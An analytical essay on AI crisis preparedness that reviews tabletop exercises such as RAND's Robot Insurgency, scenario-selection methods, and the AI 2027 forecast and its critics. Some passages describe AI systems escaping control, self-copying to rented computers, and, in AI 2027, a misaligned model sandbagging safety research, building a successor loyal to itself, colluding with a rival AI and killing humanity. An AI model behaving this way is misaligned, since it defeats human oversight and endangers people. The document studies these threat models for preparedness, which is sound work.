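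The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that otherwise resembles the present. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power control systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, about a week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They have no known motive and don't communicate.

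### Different culprits, incompatible responses

In all four runs, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China had attacked, they said, that would be an act of war, and the United States would have to respond forcefully to stop China from moving elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they said, the two countries would have to cooperate within days to lock down their networks. The last two responses require China's help, which the United States could hardly ask for while mobilising against it.

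An example with invented numbers shows how much knowing the culprit could help. Suppose the committee thinks China and uncontrolled AI agents are equally likely to be responsible. The table gives the damage that would follow from each response.

| Response | Damage if China attacked | Damage if AI agents acted alone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confront China | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| Cooperate with China | 80 | 20 | 50 |

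A committee that has to guess should cooperate, and the expected damage is then 50. If it knew the culprit, it could choose the right response and limit the damage to 20. So it should wait for the investigators as long as the delay adds less than 30 to the damage.

The players get the answer after a week, about as long as OpenAI took to find that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. But they didn't want to wait, and said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive, even disruptive, measures. That is understandable, but it makes a wrong guess about China more likely, and such a mistake could start a war.

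The players also looked for measures that would help no matter who was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be infected, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Such measures make it less dangerous to wait. The players called them "no-regret" options, which seems too generous for isolating data centres, since hospitals and banks may depend on one that turns out to be uninfected. The players admitted that they couldn't estimate the social and economic side effects of emergency action.

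### A government that has to ask

The players wanted to know what the AI was, who had built it, and whether the attack was an accident. Many pointed out that most of the people who could answer work for private companies. The government would also have to rely on the owners of the affected networks to find out what the agents were doing. It has the authority to respond to the crisis but depends on companies for most of the information it needs. This asymmetry between governments and developers exists even if the developer is honest and wants to help.

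The asymmetry is worse when the company has something to gain. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), the players first heard that China had launched a 200-billion-dollar programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed a threshold it said amounted to AGI, and asked for government support. Across six runs, the players had to decide whether to believe either claim. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. The government might therefore abandon some of its usual safeguards because of a claim it couldn't verify.

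*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises held in 2026 with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The exercises were about FlowGPT, an invented AI model that criminals use for cyberattacks. In the scenario, the state had publicly backed the model's developer. The officials couldn't judge the model's risks independently, so they depended on what the developer chose to tell them. Public funding gave them some leverage, but they lost it in the second turn because a rival released an equally capable model with few safeguards for anyone to download. They also had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, and spent time debating whether they were in one.

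These exercises all use RAND's method, so they aren't fully independent of one another. The players in Robot Insurgency came from government, RAND, universities and other research organisations. The companies weren't invited, so a lack of information from them was almost inevitable. The game therefore can't show how much information a real company would have shared, or how quickly.

An exercise that includes companies could show more about that. The American government held one in June 2024, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). More than 50 experts, including people from OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir, spent four hours at Microsoft's offices in Virginia practising how to share information between government and industry. The organisers kept the invented incident secret, as is normal for such exercises, so outsiders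 can't judge how well it went.

A government can also check the information gap without running a game. Its lawyers can find out whether a developer would have to hand over an agent's logs within hours or could refuse, and its security staff can call the developer at three in the morning to see who answers.

### No plan on the shelf

The players wanted a plan for finding infected systems, tracking them and shutting them down. They said the United States had not thought such a plan through or built what it would need to carry one out. They had no list of what to unplug first, so they fell back on the government's general list of critical industries. Many of the robots might be imports, so a shutdown would also need help from foreign manufacturers.

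Other gaps appeared in the second turn. All four groups wanted to attack the rogue agents, but nobody knew how. Ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the phone networks that everyone planned to use. In two runs, the players couldn't agree on whether to encourage the public to smash dangerous machines, because the country might need those machines to recover.

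The claim that no plan exists rests on fairly few people. The team's table lists 50 players, of whom only 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in the same run. Another run had one official and 11 analysts. An official who knew of a secret plan might also have kept quiet about it. But the game was still useful as a diagnostic, because it identified something specific that might be missing, and someone with the right clearance could quickly check whether it is.

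### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising, an older game, is about the years before a crisis. Four teams play two governments and two technology companies racing to build extremely powerful AI. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides how to spend its research effort. It may keep either choice secret. The facilitator then works out what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

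*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. In the games, companies usually stressed safety to governments but often neglected it in private. Governments reacted slowly and were always catching up with the previous generation of AI. Teams very often stole each other's models or research secrets, and the victims frequently found out only near the end of the game. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate. Running the games made the facilitators more worried about war between great powers.

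They are unusually frank about the weaknesses of this evidence. The same three people helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and they acknowledge pushing the stories in particular directions. They compared notes between games, so their impressions aren't independent. They filled in a record form after only 17 of the 43 games and relied largely on memory for the rest. Most players already knew more about AI than the general public, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry a lot about AI.

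The designers also made AI progress in the game faster than they expected in reality, to persuade players that it could surprise them. Real progress turned out to be closer to the game's pace than to their estimates. This counts in the game's favour, but it doesn't make the rest of the game realistic. For instance, start-ups appeared only as occasional shocks, although some of the most important AI companies of those years were start-ups.

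With a game like this, it is difficult to tell a discovery from a consequence of the rules. Suppose a theft succeeds on the toss of a coin and the teams attempt four thefts per game. The share of games with at least one successful theft will be about

1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%

The 94 percent figure follows from the coin and the number of attempts, so 43 such games would not show that theft is nearly inevitable, though a facilitator who watched them would conclude that it is. The attempts are better evidence because the players chose to make them, but people may steal more readily in a game, where they don't risk prison.

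### When the designers write the crisis

Robot Insurgency has the same problem in a simpler form. AI agents escape in every run because the designers wrote the escape into the scenario. Smith and colleagues say they chose to "lean into" the loss of control because people often describe the potential damage as very large, although it is unclear how it would come about. That is a reasonable way to choose a subject for an exercise, but the exercise can't show how likely the crisis is, even if it is run fifty times. Rich Girven, who works on RAND's series, describes its goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

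The players' requests are more informative, since nobody scripted them. If a committee needs a list of vulnerable systems and has none, the list is missing whether or not the crisis ever happens. But the script influences these requests too. Robot Insurgency withheld the culprit's identity for a whole turn, and the players asked for better ways to identify culprits. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which an AI-designed virus escaped and started a pandemic, and the 119 players' highest priority was better disease surveillance. A government that commissioned only one of these exercises would come away with very different priorities depending on which it chose.

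One remedy is to run the crisis again and give the players what they asked for. Smith and colleagues plan to do this, for example by letting a future group trace the attack quickly. If that group still can't agree on a response, slow attribution was not the main obstacle. This would make the exercise more like an experiment, because the result could count against the original finding. A fair comparison would need similar players in both versions and more than four runs, because one forceful former minister can change a discussion.

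Another remedy is to play many different scenarios and look for requests that recur. RAND had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times by autumn 2025, according to Girven. Attribution came up again in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, where China exploits Americans' anger about AI and job losses. Players struggled to tell protest, foreign influence and sabotage apart in time to respond, and RAND again recommends that the government learn more about what AI developers are doing. Requests that recur across such different scenarios deserve more trust, although RAND wrote all of the scenarios.

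AI companies, which have the most information, are now holding their own exercises. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported this October on the industry's private planning for worst-case events. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, the exercises cover rogue AI attacks on banks, telecommunications, power and water, and how to deal with Congress afterwards. OpenAI said that it doesn't treat its scenarios as inevitable. Such exercises are sensible, but if companies and governments rehearse separately, neither learns what it would need from the other.

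### Choosing scenarios for variety

A research team can also choose scenarios systematically instead of relying on its favourite crisis. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a way to do this. Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact and then prepare for those at the top. The British government's risk assessment leaves out novel risks that are more than two years away or have an estimated chance below one in 100,000 per year. A ranking can also mislead even when it puts the right kind of disaster at the top, as when Britain prepared for an influenza pandemic and then faced Covid-19.

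Mengesha and colleagues pick scenarios to be as different as possible and pay no attention to how likely they are. They start with four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI combined with biology, and AI combined with cyberattacks. For each class they choose three questions with two possible answers, which gives

2 × 2 × 2 = 8

combinations, and they look for a published scenario to fit each one. Four classes would make 32 scenarios, although the paper elsewhere gives the number as 28 or 29.

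Loss-of-control scenarios differ in whether a few actors or many have the dangerous capability, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has started to improve itself. Robot Insurgency seems to combine widespread agents, tangible harm and no self-improvement. If so, RAND's four runs rehearsed one of the eight kinds of scenario that these distinctions allow. A model that stays inside one company and quietly gains influence, without killing anybody, would need a very different exercise.

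Using fixed questions also makes gaps easy to see. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with an earlier American set of 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which were about terrorism. But the paper acknowledges that a different team would choose different questions. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team chose the more severe one, so the collection leans towards severe scenarios.

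### One row of the matrix

The next step is a large table with government capabilities down the side and scenarios across the top. A capability consists of an action and a target, such as "contain" and "deployment", which means cutting off AI systems that are already in use. Raters judge each capability in each scenario by five criteria:

- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for it?
- Deployable: could a competent government improvise it in time?
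- Necessary: would the response fail without it, or without something that depends on it?
- Effectiveness: does it change the outcome negligibly (1), partly (2) or greatly (3)?
- Externalities: is the harm done by using it low (1), significant (2) or severe (3)?

The following row rates the power to cut off AI systems in five scenarios, using invented ratings. In the first, an example from the paper, an unreleased model copies itself to rented computers. The government needs to cut it off, so the capability is applicable. The government probably can't improvise the legal powers and contacts within hours, so the capability is not deployable. Nothing else would stop the copies, so it is necessary and very effective, and the harm to other customers is small.

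| Scenario | Applicable | Deployable | Necessary | Effectiveness | Externalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself to rented computers | Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 1 |
| Agents have spread through water and power controls | Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Plotters use army drones with a hidden loyalty | Yes | No | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Criminals run a downloaded model on their own machines | Yes | No | No | 1 | 2 |
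| An AI-designed virus is already spreading | No | – | – | – | – |

Whether the capability looks like a good investment depends on the government's rule for counting scenarios in its favor. A cautious rule counts scenarios where the capability helps at least partly and does no severe harm, which gives two of the five. A rule that counts only decisive help without severe harm gives one. A rule that counts scenarios where the capability helps and has no substitute gives three, including the attack on water and power, where using the capability is nearly as dangerous as the attack itself.

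The timing of a rating can matter as much as the scenario. Raters have to find the earliest moment when a well-meaning government would know it should act and could still reach the target. Cutting off the agents in the second row might work on the first day, but by the second turn of Robot Insurgency, many players thought an effective response might be almost impossible.

In the team's real ratings, cutting off deployed AI ranked first under the decisive rule, which it met in 32 percent of scenarios. Getting institutions to act together met that rule in only 4 percent, but it and joint international action ranked at or near the top under almost every other rule. If this pattern holds, governments could start with coordination before they agree on how much risk to accept.

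### Twelve of thirteen

The pattern may not hold, because the team has filled in only a small part of the table. Team members rated 13 of the 65 capabilities they listed, each at most twice. Mengesha and colleagues describe the results as illustrative and say they were limited by working hours. A full table with several raters would take thousands of judgements. They tried using language models as raters, but accept that somebody must first compare the models' ratings with those of experts.

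The most alarming result concerns loss of control. Some of these scenarios needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, so a government that lacked any one of the 12 would fail. Suppose a government has a 90 percent chance of having each capability ready, and that these chances are independent. The chance that it has all 12 is

0.9¹² ≈ 0.28

So a government that is good at almost everything would still fail nearly three times out of four. Few capabilities were indispensable in the biological scenarios, partly because existing institutions can already do some of what is needed.

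There are reasons to doubt the figure of 12. The definition of "necessary" includes anything that another necessary measure depends on, which raises the count. Raters also had to judge what would happen without powers that no government has ever used. The 13 capabilities may not be typical, so it doesn't follow that a government would need 60 of the 65. It seems safer to claim only that responses to lost control have many parts and that a government can't improvise most of them. The players in Robot Insurgency reached much the same conclusion in two hours.

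Ignoring likelihood can also make the less valuable capability look better. Suppose one capability helps in 20 scenarios and another helps in two different ones, with equal benefits each time. The first scores ten times as high in the table. But if each of those two scenarios is 50 times as likely as each of the 20, the second capability is worth five times as much. Mengesha and colleagues recognise that counting every scenario equally is a choice too, but they think that adding weights would bring back the predictions they want to avoid. That is a fair reason to leave likelihood out while looking for gaps, but a finance ministry that can afford only one of the two capabilities will have to consider it.

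This problem mostly doesn't affect the team's cheapest recommendations. The team wants governments to decide in advance which institution will lead in each class of crisis, and to check which contacts they already have with AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators. New reporting laws make this more urgent. California's SB 53 and a New York law that takes effect in January 2027 rely on somebody in government being able to act on a report about a dangerous AI system. If no institution has that job, the report will go unanswered while officials argue about who is responsible, as the players did.

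## AI 2027, a scenario with dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) starts with the clumsy AI assistants of mid-2025 and works forward, often month by month, until people lose control of the future, whereas RAND's players join a crisis that has already begun. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had left OpenAI because he thought it was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He worked with Eli Lifland, a top competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen, who had founded a group that advises policymakers, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published the scenario on 3 April 2025.

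### From clumsy assistants to a committee vote

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. OpenBrain focuses on AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026, its algorithms are improving 50 percent faster than they would without AI.

In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model. In March, its successor, Agent-3, can do any coding task the best engineers can, faster and more cheaply, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. By June, the company makes about a year of algorithmic progress every month. By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. It is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended, because training often couldn't distinguish honest answers from ones that only looked honest.

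OpenBrain's safety tests show that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when testers add random noise to its workings, as if it had been doing the work badly on purpose. Someone leaks a memo about this to the New York Times. A committee of executives and officials must then decide whether to stop using Agent-4, while DeepCent, China's leading AI company, is only two months behind.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4, and AI gradually comes to run the economy and the armed forces. The American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace deal that suits them both, and in 2030 the resulting system kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

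In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to Safer-1, a weaker model that reasons in readable English. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, versus 70-fold for Agent-4, but researchers can catch it if it plots against them. To stay ahead of China, the president gives OpenBrain most of its American rivals' computing power. OpenBrain's researchers build a trustworthy successor within months, and the two countries again make a deal, but this time the American AI is on humanity's side.

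In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety, Lifland says the team thought the race ending more likely. They added the other ending partly to show what success might look like, and partly so that readers wouldn't think they were certain of disaster. They also tried to write a good ending in which people had much longer than two or three months to make AI safe, but couldn't make the international politics believable. This failed draft may be more useful than either ending, because it shows that the weakness is a shortage of time. But a few people's failure to imagine such an ending is weak evidence that none exists.

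### What the team was predicting

*AI 2027* is partly a scenario and partly a forecast, which planners usually keep separate. Its introduction states the goal as "predictive accuracy" and calls the story a best guess, but also describes it as one of many possible futures. The team extrapolated trends in computing power and test scores, ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would happen next, then discarded the draft and started again.

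Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to choose the most likely answer on the big questions, such as when AI would automate research and whether it would be misaligned. But the team also had to give Agent-4 specific goals, and Lifland recalls putting the chance of those goals at perhaps 10 or 20 percent. He also thinks the chance that misaligned AI would kill everyone is below 50 percent, although many of his co-authors put it close to 50 percent when they wrote the story.

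The year in the title is easy to misread. In November 2025, the team added a note saying that 2027 had been its most likely single year, not its median, which is the year by which the event has a 50 percent chance of having happened. Suppose a forecaster gives 5 percent to the years before 2027, 18 percent to 2027, 14 percent to 2028, 10 percent to 2029 and 8 percent to 2030. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50 percent until 2030.

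Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was about 2027 when the writing began and 2028 when the story came out. Lifland says it later moved to 2030, although he thought newer models might bring it forward again.

### What the scenario lets people check

*AI 2027* dramatises three asymmetries, and all of them lead to questions about real companies.

In August 2027, OpenBrain's AI makes algorithmic research 25 times faster, so a two-month lead over its competitors is worth about four years of ordinary progress. This makes even a small lead look decisive, which is why the committee is afraid to stop. But this part of the story already seems doubtful. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), an alternative scenario, starts from the observation that several companies were competing for the lead in early 2026, and it gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind.

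The gap between internal and public models means that OpenBrain knows about and can use systems that the public cannot. In January 2027, OpenBrain decides that Agent-2 is too dangerous to release but keeps using it for research. Kokotajlo and colleagues note in a footnote that safety researchers had long worried about companies using AI internally to speed up AI research, because people would find it harder to keep up and to make the technology safe. OpenBrain treats this danger as a reason not to inform the public.

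In AI 2027, OpenBrain has promised to show its models to Britain's AI institute before deployment. But it defines deployment as release outside the company, so in May 2027 the British still don't know about Agent-3. A lawyer could check a real agreement for that loophole in an afternoon. The check might find nothing, and if it did find the loophole, the change needed to the wording would be obvious. This small part of the story is especially useful because it passes all four tests of diagnostic use.

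The last asymmetry is that AI produces research faster than people can check it. People need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in a day. If that means three days for each copy's work, OpenBrain would need 600,000 full-time reviewers for its 200,000 copies. Instead, it uses older AI models that are less capable than the system they are supposed to supervise. An auditor could ask a real company how much of its AI-written code any person reads. Sarma and colleagues point out that the most informative records, such as logs of who or what changed the code, belong to the companies. They recommend that companies develop standard ways to track how much of their research AI does.

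### Twelve likely steps

A scenario can be unlikely even if every step in it is likely. If it has twelve steps, and each has a 90 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all twelve happening is only about 28 percent. For the whole scenario to be as likely as not, each step would need a probability of about 94 percent. If one step has only a 15 percent chance, as Agent-4's exact goals might, and the others stay at 90 percent, the total falls to about 5 percent.

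An author could try to avoid this by always choosing the most likely next event, but Lifland explains why that would also mislead. Suppose there is a 3 percent chance each month that something extraordinary happens. In any given month the best guess is that nothing will, so the author writes five quiet years. The chance of 60 quiet months in a row is only

0.97⁶⁰ ≈ 0.16

Something extraordinary is therefore 84 percent likely to happen, even though a scenario with no extraordinary event is more likely than any scenario with one in a specific month. So the team deliberately included some surprising events, and Lifland thinks it should probably have included more. He recognises that critics can easily attack these events, because each one is very unlikely to happen exactly as described.

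Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps can also understate the risk of disaster. A critic who divides a disaster into twelve steps and multiplies their probabilities has calculated the chance of only one route to it. If ten routes each have a 5 percent chance, and no two can happen together, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. In *AI 2027*, China steals Agent-2 in February, but the race would be just as close if China stole a different model in May or worked out the methods for itself.

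### Why detail persuades

People often get this arithmetic wrong by judging an event more probable when it is described in more detail, although added detail can only lower an event's probability or leave it unchanged. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published experiments showing this error in 1983. In the best-known one, they described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had cared about social justice as a student, and asked whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85 percent of participants chose the second, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

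Another of their experiments is closer to scenario writing. In 1982, they questioned 115 people at a conference on forecasting, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then break off relations. The average estimates were 0.14 percent for the break alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion followed by the break. The longer story seemed more than three times as likely, presumably because the invasion gave participants a reason for the break.

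Imagining an outcome can have a similar effect. In an experiment that John Carroll published in 1978, people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 presidential election thought his victory more likely than did people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. Steven Sherman and colleagues showed in 1985 that the effect depends on how easy the outcome is to imagine. When they asked students to imagine catching an invented disease, those given familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those given vague ones, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to.

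Lifland openly wants some of this effect. He told AXRP that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, and that Alexander's rewriting probably contributed a lot to the project's success. If the experiments apply here, readers may overestimate the chance of a leaked memo and a dramatic vote, and underestimate dangers that are harder to picture, such as the slow build-up of smaller harms that Bales describes. Researchers could test this by giving some people the story and others a plain list of the same claims, and asking both groups for probabilities.

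Detail can reasonably change a forecast. An analyst who had never thought of an invasion of Poland should raise her estimate of a diplomatic break after hearing about it, because she has learned of a new way the break could happen. But she can't reasonably give the invasion and the break together a higher probability than the break alone. Tversky and Kahneman also found that far fewer people made this kind of mistake when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description than when asked for percentages. A reader of *AI 2027* could likewise imagine 100 possible futures and ask in how many China steals a model, and in how many of those the theft leads to the rest of the scenario.

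### Preparing for part of a story

A planner can use a scenario even if the whole story is unlikely. In the twelve-step example, the probability that the first four steps all happen is about 66 percent, and a precaution against the fourth step is useful whether or not the last eight follow. In the rule that a precaution is worthwhile when p is greater than C/L, p should be the probability of the harm that the precaution prevents, not of the whole story.

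Parts that recur in different scenarios matter even more. Suppose a planner has eight incompatible scenarios, each with a 5 percent chance, and in six of them a company secretly uses a model much stronger than anything it has released. The chance of such secrecy is then at least 30 percent. Better reporting of internal models would help in all six.

This reply only supports preparing for the parts that are likely. The early steps in *AI 2027* mostly extend known trends. The later ones, such as an AI deliberately designing its successor to serve itself, have much less evidence behind them, but the catastrophe depends on them. The team warns that its story is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards. It thinks the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly be five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

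### Grading the first two years

The AI Futures Project has graded its own predictions. Early in 2026, it estimated that AI had progressed in 2025 at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. It later revised this to about 75 percent, and in August 2026 gave a range of 70 to 90 percent.

If the pace stayed constant from publication onwards, the main dates would move roughly as follows.

| Pace | AI that can do any coding task the best engineers can | Superintelligence, far better than people at every mental task |
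|---|---|---|
| 100% (as written) | March 2027 | December 2027 |
| 90% | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | November 2027 | November 2028 |
| 70% | January 2028 | February 2029 |
| 65% | April 2028 | May 2029 |

On this reading, the scenario is late by months or a year and a half, not decades. But the later dates depend on AI speeding up its own development, which a constant pace may not capture. The grade also mainly covers the extrapolated part of the story, and progress in test scores is not evidence that a future system will scheme against its developers.

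It is encouraging that the team published a mark as low as 65 percent, but people who grade their own work choose which predictions to count and how to combine them. Independent grades for the whole scenario are much harder to find, but outsiders have measured the trend the team relied on heavily. METR estimates the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system can complete half the time. *AI 2027* has this length doubling every four months from 2024 onwards. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, using a stricter measure that requires success 80 percent of the time, so the trend has held up well.

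But the scenario requires faster progress than that trend. By March 2027, its AI can complete tasks that would take a person years, with 80 percent reliability. METR estimated that the best model it tested in March 2026 could complete tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, with 50 percent reliability. Three more doublings in the following year would give 128 hours, or about three working weeks. METR's figure is a lower bound because its tasks are too short to measure the best models properly, but reaching years by March 2027 would still require a sharp acceleration.

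### A curve that reaches infinity

That acceleration was the main target of titotal, a physicist who writes under a pseudonym and who published a long critique of the team's timeline model in June 2025. In one version of the model, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, then even an infinite number of doublings takes only

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

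The curve therefore reaches infinity in under four years. titotal objected that the date hardly depends on AI's starting ability. Suppose AI can do 15-minute tasks today and needs 16 doublings to reach tasks that take about eight working years. The table below compares this with an AI that starts with tasks about a million times shorter and so needs 20 extra doublings.

| | Starting at 15 minutes | Starting a million times lower |
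|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 4.5 months | 72 months | 162 months |
| Each doubling is 10% shorter than the last | 37 months | 44 months |

With the accelerating curve, starting the model from an AI that can barely do anything delays the forecast by only seven months. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption of acceleration, and titotal found the evidence for that assumption thin. He also complained that the model's complexity made it look more rigorous than it was, and that people were basing life decisions on it.

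The team defends the curve by arguing that task length should eventually stop mattering. A person who can manage a two-year project can usually manage a four-year one without learning many new skills, so later doublings may be easier than early ones. This is a fair reason to expect some acceleration, but it doesn't establish the 10 percent figure.

Lifland told AXRP that titotal had made some good points and that the team had changed the model as a result. He also said that another critic, Peter Johnson, had noticed problems earlier. In July 2025, the team moved its median back by 1.5 years. Lifland still thinks titotal was too dismissive of this kind of work in general.

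He also says that the team did much of the work on the timeline model late in the project, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. The team used the model mainly to explain its reasoning, and based the overall dates on Kokotajlo's judgement when the writing began. So a flaw in the model doesn't refute the scenario, but the model also supports the 2027 date much less than readers might have assumed.

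### Fast laboratories and slow economies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published "AI as Normal Technology" in the same month as *AI 2027*. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, but over decades. After a method is invented, companies have to build products with it, and customers have to reorganise their work. Factories took around 40 years to benefit much from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that intelligence alone gives a system power over people, and they expect ordinary measures such as audits, monitoring and limited access to keep AI under control.

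The AI Futures Project replied that people have taken up AI much faster than earlier technologies, and that capable AI could help companies adopt it. A better reply is that OpenBrain doesn't need customers to change anything, because in the scenario it uses Agent-4 inside its own data centres, where there are no old factories to redesign. Slow adoption elsewhere then doesn't protect anyone, and may make the danger harder to notice. Sarma and colleagues treat the speed of progress inside laboratories and the speed of adoption outside them as separate questions, so Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that adoption will be slow even if Kokotajlo's team is right that laboratory progress will be fast.

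The main disagreement is about whether AI research itself faces obstacles that would slow it down. OpenBrain's 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times faster than people, but they speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold in total because they have to wait for computers to run experiments. If this waiting slows research much more than the team assumes, progress would accelerate only modestly. Companies could already measure this by comparing how much work AI does for them with how much faster their models improve.

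The two sides published a joint essay in the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025. They agreed that AI is a normal technology for now, that very strong AGI deployed in the near future would not be one, and that governments should watch for a secret acceleration inside a company. People who disagree by decades about the date can therefore still agree on what to check, which is a strong argument for using the scenario as a diagnostic.

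### What happens when the vice president reads it

A published scenario can change what it describes, an effect known as reflexivity. *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) discusses the attention AI 2027 had already drawn twelve days after its publication. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the scenario's readers included Vice President JD Vance. Lifland says that it got more attention than he had expected, and that some people are now entering AI safety work because of it.

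The scenario could influence officials in opposite directions. One who reads it might conclude that a company should not use its strongest model in secret. Another might conclude that a two-month lead over China decides everything and push for faster development, although Kokotajlo and colleagues say they prefer the choice to slow down. The Axios report establishes that Vance read the scenario, but not that it changed any of his decisions. Better evidence of influence would be a law, contract or company rule whose drafters say they took it from the story.

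Language models learn from text on the internet, and the *AI 2027* team remarks that science-fiction tropes seem to show up in AI behaviour. Later models could therefore learn from a widely copied story about an AI that deceives its makers, unless developers filter it out. Nobody seems to have shown that *AI 2027* has had this effect, but developers could test for it by training small models with and without such stories.

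Reflexivity also makes predictions look better supported than they are. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they may all make the same mistake. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Sarma and colleagues thank him for commenting on their review of forecasting. Agreement on dates among people who know each other is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of strangers.

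In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo about the plan, stress that it "is not a prediction of what will happen". If governments adopted it, the later dates in *AI 2027* would almost certainly turn out to be wrong, which its authors would welcome. A grader would then need to know why progress had slowed before counting those errors against the scenario.

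## Insurers' estimates for events that have never happened

In 2024, the US Treasury asked insurers how much they would have lost if a car bomb had spread radioactive material over central Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. Like *AI 2027*, the scenario had a date, but it was clearly not a forecast because that day had already passed without an attack. The question was part of an annual survey, which the Treasury announced in the Federal Register's *2024 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2024). The scenario changes every year, according to a later notice in the Federal Register (2026).

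After the attacks of September 2001, insurers lacked the data to price terrorism cover, and many raised their premiums sharply or excluded terrorism, according to a report by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* adds that cover was largely unavailable for most of 2002. Congress then required insurers to offer it and promised that the government would share the losses from a large attack, which gives the government a financial reason to ask for insurers' estimates.

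The Treasury's scenario for a radioactive bomb specified the street corner, the wind direction and the area the contamination would reach. An insurer could look up which buildings in that area it covered on the day of the imagined attack, for how much, and how many people worked in them. If it covered 30 buildings for 40 million dollars each and expected the damage to come to a tenth of their value, it would report a loss of 120 million dollars. Given only "a radioactive bomb in an American city", the same insurer couldn't say whether it would lose anything.

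The insurers' estimated losses from the imagined attack on Atlanta came to about 10.1 billion dollars, according to the U.S. Treasury, not counting small insurers. Captive insurers, which companies set up to insure themselves, would bear more than half of that. They and foreign insurers would receive all of the government's payments, because the larger conventional insurers have much higher deductibles. The government would then recover 140 percent of its payments by adding a surcharge for everyone who buys commercial insurance. Anyone who thinks this is a bad way to share the cost can argue for changing it now, even if no such attack ever happens.

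The total covers only insured losses, and many insurers exclude radioactive contamination from everything except workers' compensation, so the real damage could be much larger. It also depends heavily on the scenario. For one nuclear power station near New York, the Treasury's models gave property losses of 3.9 billion dollars for an attack that left the reactor's safety systems working, and 240.8 billion for one that disabled them. Insurance Journal (2006) reported that actuaries had put insured losses from the largest New York attack they modelled at 778 billion.

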